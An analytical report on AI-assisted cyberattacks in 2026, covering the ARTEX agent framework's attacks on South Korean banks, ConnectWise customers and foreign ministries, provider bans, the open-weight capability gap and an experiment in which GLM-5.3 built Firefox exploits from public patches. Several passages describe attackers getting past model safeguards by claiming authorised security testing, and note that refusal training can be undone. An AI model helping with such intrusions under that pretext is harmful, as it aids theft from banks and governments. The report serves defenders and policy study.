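A skilled group may lose little from a ban, as a North Korean hacking campaign shows. In October 2024, Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the group's four new accounts before it had sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two. Yet the campaign, which infects software developers through fake job interviews, went on to produce new malware and compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside research that Anthropic cites. The ban may have kept the group from working faster, but the group evidently had other ways to build and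 update its tools.

Lakana 360 is harder to judge. It will need changes as Mali's mobile operators replace equipment and people adopt new ways of communicating, and the consultant has lost the model that did most of the engineering. Nobody outside the project knows whether the consultant understands the code well enough to maintain it. But ANSE is a state agency that could hire programmers or pay for another model, and the local models it already runs might be able to make some repairs. ANSE can keep using the platform for now, though parts of it may eventually stop working if nobody maintains it.

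## The ARTEX attacks of autumn 2026, run mainly on open-weight models

Mali's intelligence service uses local models to write its dossiers. In principle, an attacker could run a whole hacking campaign the same way, with no provider to read the traffic or close the account. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) argues that this happened in autumn 2026, when several groups used a free tool called ARTEX against banks, government ministries and the customers of an American software company. The attackers relied mainly on open-weight models, as far as the models have been identified. But the best-documented attacker was probably renting access to them, so a supplier could have cut it off.

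### How ARTEX works

ARTEX automates penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a lead agent coordinates other agents that plan and carry out the attack, from scouting the target to copying data out of it.

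The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) explains that ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. ARTEX therefore does much the same job as the framework that the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 built around Claude Code, except that anyone could download it. A user who loses access to one model can presumably connect another without rebuilding anything.

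*Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, an FBI alert issued on 13 November 2026, reports malicious use of the tool since at least August. It warns that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once.

### The South Korean banks

The first Korean breaches came to light on 30 September. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that they affected at least seven financial institutions and at least 68,000 people, while the FBI's figure is about 67,000 people. Two institutions account for nearly all of these people. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,000 at Shinhan Bank. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026) in the Korea Times article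 *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. Shinhan's lost data included phone numbers, incomes and loan limits, which loan scammers could use.

The attacker got into one bank through a service that brokers use to check on loan applications, and into another through a system that supports employees working on their phones. Vehent says both services gave out sensitive records without properly checking whether the requester was entitled to see them, a fault that security testers have been reporting for twenty years. ARTEX probably helped most with finding such services quickly across many banks. Once the attacker had found one, an ordinary script could have repeated the same query thousands of times.

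Investigators identified ARTEX from the attacker's own servers. An early clue was Chinese text associated with ARTEX in the title of a web page on one server. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike then linked the attacks to a single network address. According to Coker, that address hosted a copy of ARTEX and a folder that anyone could open. A document in the folder led CrowdStrike to a second server, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held ARTEX settings and records of the attacker's Claude Code sessions.

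In one session, the attacker asked for a CV as a security researcher. The CV listed an age of 26 and a location in Maoming, in southern China, and CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker. They are weak evidence of identity, though, because the attacker had earlier given a birth date in 2007, which doesn't fit that age. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) adds that a man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. In another session, the attacker asked where people sell stolen Korean data, so they may have planned how to make money only after the theft.

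### ConnectWise and Vapor Panda

ConnectWise makes software for managing other companies' IT. Its Cloud Backup service backs up customers' Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace data, so it has standing permission to enter their systems. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes an October attack through this service to Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state.

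The group first tried guessing passwords. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports more than 151,000 failed attempts over four days against 327 accounts at eight organisations, and no successes. Nearly all the responses were lockouts, an ordinary defence that freezes an account after too many wrong passwords. The group turned to ConnectWise on 15 October, the day after this campaign ended. Stolen Cloud Backup credentials let its agents enter customers' Microsoft 365 systems as a trusted application. The agents changed credentials and administrator roles in some of those systems so that they could return.

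Microsoft says the group reached more than 2,250 customer environments but doesn't say how many it compromised, and it cautions that a successful login doesn't necessarily mean the group stole data. The FBI later said the attack "enabled access" to all of them, which could suggest a larger break-in than Microsoft has established. The widely quoted rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute is also a poor measure of the damage, since Kapko gives the same number as the peak rate of failed password guesses.

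A better measure of speed is the time from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access. This took less than three hours in several cases, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). Most of the group's attempts failed, but Microsoft found that the group still gained lasting privileged access at many organisations.

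CrowdStrike observed a third campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. Starting on 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports nine confirmed break-ins in total, fewer than one in twenty of the targets. There may have been others that CrowdStrike couldn't confirm. A low success rate matters less to a group whose agents can try many targets in parallel.

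Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 may be two names for the same group. Both have been active since 2021 and used ARTEX in October against governments, think tanks, and defence and semiconductor companies.

### Who ran the models

In the Korean attacks, ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, an open-weight model. The attacker also ran Claude Code sessions on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and on Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI. Vehent treats all three models as open-weight, but that is doubtful for Grok, because xAI has published the weights of some older versions and has generally sold its newest ones as a hosted service.

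The attacker could have downloaded DeepSeek and run it privately, but Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker "likely" reached it through a reseller. If so, the reseller could have closed the account, and the company running the model for the reseller, whether DeepSeek or another, could have cut off the traffic.

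It is also unclear whether a Claude model took part. Claude Code is a program that people can connect to other companies' models, as this attacker did. News reports describe the attacker asking Claude where to sell the stolen data, but those requests may have gone to GLM or Grok. If they did go to Claude, Anthropic could have noticed someone trying to sell stolen bank records, but a ban at that point would have been too late to prevent the theft.

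There is less evidence about the espionage campaigns. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) mentions DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM", which suggests the group was paying for at least one of them. Neither Kapko nor Greig names the model behind the ConnectWise attack.

*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that Vapor Panda's agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads, on planning alone in one intrusion. A hosting provider could have noticed an account that busy, although programmers who use coding agents heavily can have very busy accounts too. Handling the same volume privately would require powerful hardware, which a state group could afford but someone trying to sell stolen bank records on Telegram might not.

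The FBI reports that DeepSeek's Flash models are the main models used on the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that investigators have examined, because they are capable enough, they are cheap, and they don't visibly refuse work that the user presents as penetration testing. None of these reasons requires self-hosting. Attackers may have chosen DeepSeek just because it was good value, and protection from bans may have been a side benefit or not a consideration at all.

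### Vehent's argument about takedowns

Vehent begins with cases where providers succeeded. Microsoft and OpenAI disabled the accounts of five state-affiliated groups in February 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025, and Anthropic shut down GTG-1002. In each case, a company hosted the model and was willing to cut off access. Vehent calls this "a control that only exists while the attacker chooses to be a customer". An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately has no account to suspend, and no abuse team sees the requests.

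This is correct about attackers who self-host, but the Korean case is a poor example. Vehent writes as though the ARTEX operators ran their own models, but CrowdStrike's finding about the reseller suggests they didn't. He also cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which warns defenders not to rely on model companies' safeguards because attackers can run models locally. That is good advice, but it doesn't show that these attackers did so. Another of his examples, the LameHug malware, used an open-weight model but reached it through Hugging Face, which could have revoked its tokens.

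His best evidence comes from Google, which observed a China-linked group installing open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. The victim then pays for the computing, and no AI company sees the prompts. The cloud company or the victim might still notice the unexplained computing use, but they would have no record of what the group had asked the model to do.

Open weights also make bans less effective against attackers who rent access to a model rather than run it themselves. Anthropic and its partners are the only legitimate suppliers of Claude, so someone whom Anthropic bans must deceive it, steal an API key, find a reseller or accept a different model. Many companies can host DeepSeek, so an attacker banned by one can get the same model from another, and might need only a new key.

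A ban also depends on the host looking for misuse and acting on it. In *Dark models*, Kang Lee (2026) argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop because the companies behind those models don't report criminal misuse. Those companies may still ban people without announcing it. In the Korean case, neither Coker nor Bot Mutiny reports that any supplier closed the attacker's account, so the case provides no direct evidence of what a ban would have done.

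### Detection without a provider

No provider raised the alarm, so defenders had to find these attacks from the victims' side. Vehent explains why this was difficult in Korea. The attacker sent properly formed requests from dozens of addresses in several countries to services built to answer them, and left no malicious program for a scanner to catch. The signs included a single session that accessed an unusual number of records, or large amounts of sensitive data leaving at once. Each could have an innocent explanation, so a bank had to notice several together.

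Victims and security companies still found the attacks fairly quickly. The Korean breaches became public within days of the campaign's start in late September. After warnings from Microsoft and other security companies, ConnectWise shut down several services on 17 October, two days after Storm-0940 began targeting it. GTG-1002, by comparison, had been attacking organisations for up to two weeks before Anthropic detected it. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because the ARTEX attackers were noisy, with one group sending 151,000 wrong passwords in four days.

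ConnectWise could also cut off the attackers, much as an AI provider can. Shutting down Cloud Backup closed that route into every customer's systems at once, whatever model the attackers were using. But it also left legitimate customers without the service. ConnectWise began restoring services four days later and expected the work to take several more days. The shutdown also wouldn't have removed credentials that the agents had already created inside customers' systems.

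After the first alarm, the attackers' carelessness helped investigators a great deal. Vapor Panda's ARTEX controller sometimes exposed its tools, target files and agent transcripts to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts. They gave CrowdStrike part of what a provider would have had in its logs, including the agents' work on targets that hadn't yet noticed anything. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles. The FBI thinks there are many more behind firewalls. Attackers can put theirs behind firewalls too once they learn how CrowdStrike found the exposed ones.

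Even an attacker who self-hosts a model needs servers and domains, which authorities can sometimes seize. According to Kang Lee, in August 2026 the US Justice Department seized domains used by a scanning platform and a relay network that Chinese contractors operated. The contractors had been active since 2018, so such seizures can come very late.

Open models are useful to defenders too. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first asked a closed model for help, but the model's safeguards made it refuse. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open model, according to Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026).

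### How typical the attacks are

The ARTEX attacks were part of a wider wave. Microsoft executive Igor Tsyganskiy, quoted by Kapko, said that AI-driven attacks had been going on since early October and that the ConnectWise attack was "one of many". Microsoft also found several groups in different regions using ARTEX, and the security company Zscaler reported ARTEX attacks on dozens of industries, according to Greig. These accounts don't include the number of attackers who ran their own models.

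The security company ReliaQuest had found evidence of self-hosting earlier in the year. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* ("Hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse"), summarises its annual report on AI in cybercrime. Safeguards on the leading hosted models interrupted criminals' attacks partway through, and tricks for getting around the safeguards didn't work reliably. Some criminals therefore moved to uncensored open models, including versions of Qwen and Mistral. These were weaker but more predictable, and no cloud provider could end the session because the criminals ran them locally.

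Antipov's headline overstates the case, though. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) describes attacks between May and August by four groups working in Chinese, Indonesian, Russian, and a mix of Spanish and English. They used mostly Claude and some DeepSeek. All four got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming that the work was authorised security testing. One group, which mainly targeted Argentine health care, compromised at least 15 organisations.

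Another attacker used both kinds of model in September and October. According to Forlini, the attacker's agents tried more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The attacker used about $5,000 worth of tokens from DeepSeek and Claude, or roughly $50 per breach. Since someone paid by the token, at least part of the operation must have run on hosted models.

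| Attacks | Models reported | Access to the models |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | DeepSeek, GLM and Grok | DeepSeek probably through a reseller |
| ConnectWise customers | None named by Kapko or Greig | Unknown |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and a second commercial model | Unclear, but probably hosted in part |
| Four groups, May to August | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Claude hosted, DeepSeek unclear |
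| About 100 companies | DeepSeek and Claude | Attacker paid for tokens |

Clear cases of self-hosting are harder to find. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky had used or experimented with local models, but this falls short of running a campaign on them. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for scouting and malware development. Kang Lee, who reports this, doesn't say where the models ran. In a July attack on Taiwan's government, agents compromised at least 85 accounts in four days, and investigators couldn't determine which model directed the agents.

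The shortage of clear cases of self-hosting may partly reflect how researchers find them. The four groups in CrowdStrike's study had all left their servers open, as the Korean attacker had. An attacker careful enough to keep prompts away from a provider would probably also password-protect the server, so self-hosting may be more common than the published cases suggest. Still, these cases show that many attackers don't self-host, including some who broke into many organisations.

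### Withdrawing the attack tools

A tool's developer can't recall copies that attackers already have, just as a model's developer can't recall downloaded weights. On 8 October, after the Korean attacks became public, Autumn-27 closed ARTEX's source code and announced that there would be no more public updates. Storm-0940 attacked ConnectWise's customers a week later, and Vapor Panda's campaign began two days after that. The FBI found ARTEX still circulating as archived copies, modified versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO.

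CyberStrikeAI, a similar open-source tool, followed the same course on a larger scale. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the tool in late September and removed it from GitHub about two months later because attackers were using it. By then, GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies (forks), and independent copies remain available.

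The withdrawals may have some effect over time, because someone else now has to fix faults and adapt the tools to new models, and a copy from a stranger could contain malware aimed at whoever runs it. ThreatBook warned users about the safety of forks for this reason. But attackers can also switch to other tools. The Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned in November about attacks using ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and two other frameworks, and Switzerland's agency said the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October.

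## How much capability attackers lose by moving to open-weight models

The ARTEX attackers broke into banks and foreign ministries mainly with open-weight models, so these models are good enough for some attacks. But an attacker who switches to one from the best hosted model loses some capability. In autumn 2026, open-weight models were about six months behind the best hosted models in cybersecurity, a gap that matters much more for some attacks than for others.

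### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and hosted models in months. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and look for the date when a hosted model first reached the same score.

Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading hosted models in cyber capability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate uses the Cyber ECI, an index that combines results from many cybersecurity tests. For an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI gathered about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5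 from April (162). The leading hosted models had reached 171 by October. Some scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

The gap in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. On 3 December, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

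Government testers have concentrated on hacking. In summer 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 matched the best hosted models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. It estimates that open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

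The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3 on the same network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models completed it in six and seven. The testers also tested models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

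GLM-5.3 came out after that test and is stronger. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). But the security research firm Irregular found that it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, even counting those it completed just once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that this was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

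### Why the estimates differ

Epoch's figure is about twice Raschka's, probably mainly because they measured different abilities. Hosted models improved unusually fast at hacking in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. Open-weight developers had to catch up with those jumps, while progress in other subjects was steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of four months for general ability in May and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning in September.

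The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Epoch made its estimate about two months after GLM-5.3 came out in August. At release, the same method would have given a gap of roughly four to five months.

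The size of the measured gap can also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Training on public questions, which can happen by accident, raises a model's score more than its ability to solve new problems. Since attackers mostly face systems the model hasn't seen, the private tests may better indicate how much capability attackers lose. Mantell and Stewart also report that when Epoch gave models 11 tasks from its own research and design work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

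All of these figures compare what the models can do, but an attacker may not be able to get them to do all of it. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards for their tests, but a criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past them. An attacker whose requests Claude keeps blocking may lose little by moving to GLM-5.3, and may even get more help from it. Attackers who can get past the safeguards, as the espionage group GTG-1002 did, would lose something closer to the measured gap.

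### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox exploits

It is hard to tell from an index score what an attacker could do with a model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a more direct test of GLM-5.3, on the Firefox browser.

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it sends the updated browser to users. During this interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack users who don't have the update yet. Until recently, this took a lot of time and expertise, or access to one of the strongest hosted models.

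Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on the day that version was released. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they first told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached the standard release, then gave it no further help. They also built a realistic offline environment where it could test its attacks.

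Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model first had to recognise which changes concerned security. It then chose which flaws to use and how to combine them. In one attempt, it used a memory bug to read and change data inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file it was trying to steal. It diagnosed crashes, abandoned approaches that didn't work and added further stages. The final attack only required someone to visit a web page, which then copied a file from their computer and sent it to the attacker.

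GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The researchers allowed it 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The computing cost about $1,000 per version. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second flaw that was not yet public. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder.

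The model failed against Chrome, even after Epoch spent about another $100,000 trying. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They thought Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a few days later, might be that model.

GLM-5.3's perfect record on Firefox doesn't mean it has caught up with the best hosted models. In a comparable test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, but it had to run its own code in the browser, and Anthropic counted successes for each patch. GLM-5.3 only had to steal a file, and it could choose the fixes that looked most promising.

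Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack, and that an attacker would also have to put the page containing it online and get people to visit. The visitors would have to be using a vulnerable version of Firefox, which now issues updates every week, and the attacker would then have to make use of whatever they stole. Criminals already do most of these things in phishing campaigns, though, so the exploit was probably the hardest part to get.

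Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, including preliminary tests and work on the offline environment. An attacker wouldn't need to repeat all of that work, but the $1,000 cost of one attack excludes building and testing the setup.

Epoch used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies instead of running its own copy. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, and none of the companies, including Zhipu, blocked it. An attacker doing the same thing might not have needed to self-host either.

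### Small differences in a long chain

The Firefox attack had several stages, and breaking into a company's network can take dozens. A model that is slightly less reliable at each stage can be much less reliable over the whole attack.

Suppose an attack has 30 steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and a single failure ends the attack. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will complete all 30 with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. For a model that succeeds 95% of the time, the figure is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The weaker model is three percentage points worse at each step, but it completes fewer than half as many attacks.

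If the simulated network's 32 steps were equally hard, a model that completed the attack once in ten attempts would succeed at about 93% of steps, and one that completed it six or seven times would succeed at 98–99%. Ten attempts are too few for an accurate estimate, but a fairly small gap at each step can clearly produce a large gap in completed attacks.

Retries greatly narrow the difference. If both models can retry each step once and always detect when the first try has failed, the stronger one completes 99% of attacks and the weaker one 93%. Retries help less when a model misses a failure, because it carries on and the attack fails later for reasons that are harder to find. Claude sometimes made this mistake in the GTG-1002 campaign, when it reported passwords that didn't work.

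A person can reduce this problem by writing a small program that checks whether each step worked. The same check works with any model, and weaker models benefit more because they make more mistakes.

| What happens after a failed step | 98% success per step | 95% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| The attack ends | 55% | 21% |
| One retry, but the model notices only half its failures | 74% | 45% |
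| One retry, and a check catches every failure | 99% | 93% |
| Unlimited retries, but one failure in five alerts the victim and ends the attack | 88% | 73% |

Retries can't make up for an ability that a model lacks. In an earlier Firefox test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 an automatic check and about 350 chances to exploit one bug. It succeeded, but across hundreds of chances at dozens of bugs it produced only two exploits. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's simulated network up to step 11, then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had trouble with such a long task. Either way, its failures were spread unevenly along the chain, contrary to the simple calculation's assumption.

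A weaker model's low price makes repeated attempts practical if the model can do every step some of the time. UK AISI put the cost of one long run on the network at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek was the weakest of the three.

How freely an attacker can retry depends mostly on where the failures happen. In Epoch's experiment, every crash happened on the researchers' own systems, so no Firefox user could have noticed. The Russian group GTG-20006 could likewise test its malware against security products before using it on anyone. But a failed login or a crashed program on the victim's network may set off an alarm. The victim can then change passwords, disconnect machines and look for the intruder, and the attacker may not get a second chance. UK AISI's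 test network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so its results probably overstate the danger that models needing many attempts pose to a well-defended company.

Attackers who don't care whom they hit can also try another target when an attack fails. If the weaker model in the example has a 21% chance against each target, trying three similar targets gives it a 52% chance of at least one success, about the same as the stronger model's chance against one. A spy who wants a particular ministry's files can't switch targets, and so has more reason to want the best model available.

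### Do attackers need the best models?

Some people value the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI describes it this way, and Anthropic planned its release of Mythos Preview around the same idea, giving the model only to selected defenders in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. They think GLM-5.3 has now significantly increased what malicious actors can do, partly because its safeguards are weak.

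Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with Zhipu and sells access to models with stronger safeguards. But Mythos Preview did have a head start, since GLM-5.3 came out about four months later and still scores five points lower on Epoch's index.

But finding flaws early helps only if the fixes reach users. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can give attackers the information they need. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out, and then deliver them faster. Otherwise, the fixes that defenders publish during their months of preparation may give people with open-weight models hints about many flaws.

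The opposing view is that most criminals need only a fixed level of capability, which open-weight models have already passed or soon will. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that opportunistic attackers don't need to discover new flaws because victims still haven't fixed ones that are years old. Real attacks are also much simpler than many cybersecurity benchmark puzzles, since criminals generally take the easiest route to money. A model that can find an unpatched server and write a convincing email may be all they need, in which case the difference between 160 and 171 points would hardly matter to them.

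If this is right, a steady six-month gap only delays any particular crime. Suppose a hosted model first became good enough for some kind of fraud in March. An open-weight model would be good enough by about September, and would remain so even if hosted models moved further ahead.

The argument is convincing for ordinary crime, including the South Korean bank attacks, in which the attacker exploited old and well-known kinds of flaws. It is weaker for attacks on well-defended targets, where the skill attackers need rises as defenders improve. Defenders now have AI too, and if they use it to fix the old flaws, criminals will need to find newer ones. The six-month lag of open-weight models could then start to matter to criminals who can ignore it today.

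In a June newsletter for the legal and security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. That was premature for the hardest work, since Kimi K3 failed to take full control in any of its 41 tests the following month, but it looks more reasonable after GLM-5.3.

### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, wrote in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had since crossed the same threshold of ability, and that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after Zhipu released its weights. He expected such a leak to cause more security incidents, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends.

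This contradicted Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

Lambert returned to the question on 30 October, after a month of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks that some people were calling "Black October". He largely stood by what he had written, but said he was nervous about it and wasn't a cybersecurity expert. He was less sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting disaster. He said his view was closer to the idea that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. Hugging Face's use of an open model to respond to the July attack is one example that supports this view.

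The timing weakens Lambert's original argument. Defenders had been using Mythos to find flaws for months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had a somewhat better model than GLM-5.3 and many more unpatched flaws to use it on. A quiet September therefore doesn't show that an April leak would have been harmless.

Wiblin's prediction hasn't had a fair test either, because the leak he worried about didn't happen. But the evidence since then counts somewhat against his stronger wording. GLM-5.3 isn't far behind Mythos Preview, yet Lambert wrote at the end of October that the chaos had so far been confined to people running large digital products. This could change, since some attacks may be undiscovered or still in preparation.

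### The cost of running a model privately

Renting an open-weight model costs an attacker less than using a comparable closed one and requires no special equipment. Self-hosting is harder because the best open-weight models are very large. Even the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Compressed to four bits each, the parameters would take up about 160 gigabytes of memory, around five times what a high-end gaming graphics card has.

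*a year to fix security* argues that almost anyone with "a bit of savings" can run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night. That seems right for someone who pays a host by the token, but more doubtful for someone who wants to own the hardware, because the model needs far more fast memory than an ordinary office or gaming computer has.

If an attacker rents a server to run the model, the rental company could still close the account after a complaint, but it wouldn't normally see the prompts. At $2 to $4 an hour for each data-centre chip, renting eight for 48 hours would cost roughly $800 to $1,500, about the same as one of Epoch's Firefox attacks. The attacker would also have to install the model, connect it to the attack tools and keep everything working, though ARTEX and similar frameworks already provide much of the tooling.

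These costs are small for a state, or for a gang that earns hundreds of thousands of dollars from a single victim. They could be a real obstacle for a teenager or a small-time fraudster, who might settle for a smaller model on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. If that still holds, attackers who run a model at home for complete privacy give up as much as a year of progress, about twice the lag of the best open-weight models. In hacking, that year includes the large gains of April 2026.

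Attackers who move to open-weight models lose little capability to refusals because, according to UK AISI, people who have a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse.

### Learning from hosted models

The gap might be longer if open-weight developers couldn't learn from hosted models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu collected American models' graded solutions to hacking exercises. Without such solutions to train on, a developer would have to pay experts to write them or have its own model find them by trial and error. A developer can start collecting them as soon as a better hosted model goes on sale.

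It is hard to say how many months copying another model's answers saves. Zhipu still needed a strong model of its own to train, and copying doesn't normally take a developer much beyond the copied model's level. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that the simplest explanation for such a relatively small model matching the leading public American ones is that Zhipu, which has developed GLM models since 2021, is very good at its work. Skill and copying could both have contributed, since a skilled team would also make better use of the copied answers.

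If copying does save much time, banning the accounts that Chinese developers use for it could make attackers wait longer for a downloadable model with the same skills, including attackers who have never had an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. But a developer can switch to whichever American model is least protected, as Zhipu did. Bans also wouldn't weaken GLM-5.3, whose weights attackers can already download.

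## What a ban costs an attacker, and how good the evidence is

An attacker who loses a Claude account can get another one or move to an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. Which option is cheaper depends on how long accounts last and what the attacker loses with each ban. Both are hard to measure, because nearly all the evidence comes from attackers whom a provider caught or who left their files exposed online.

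### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user did and matched the summaries against MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

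Most of the 832 users wanted help with preparation. While 560 used Claude to write malware, only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network. The bans may explain part of the difference, because if Anthropic closes an account while the user is still writing malware, the later stages of the attack never appear in its records.

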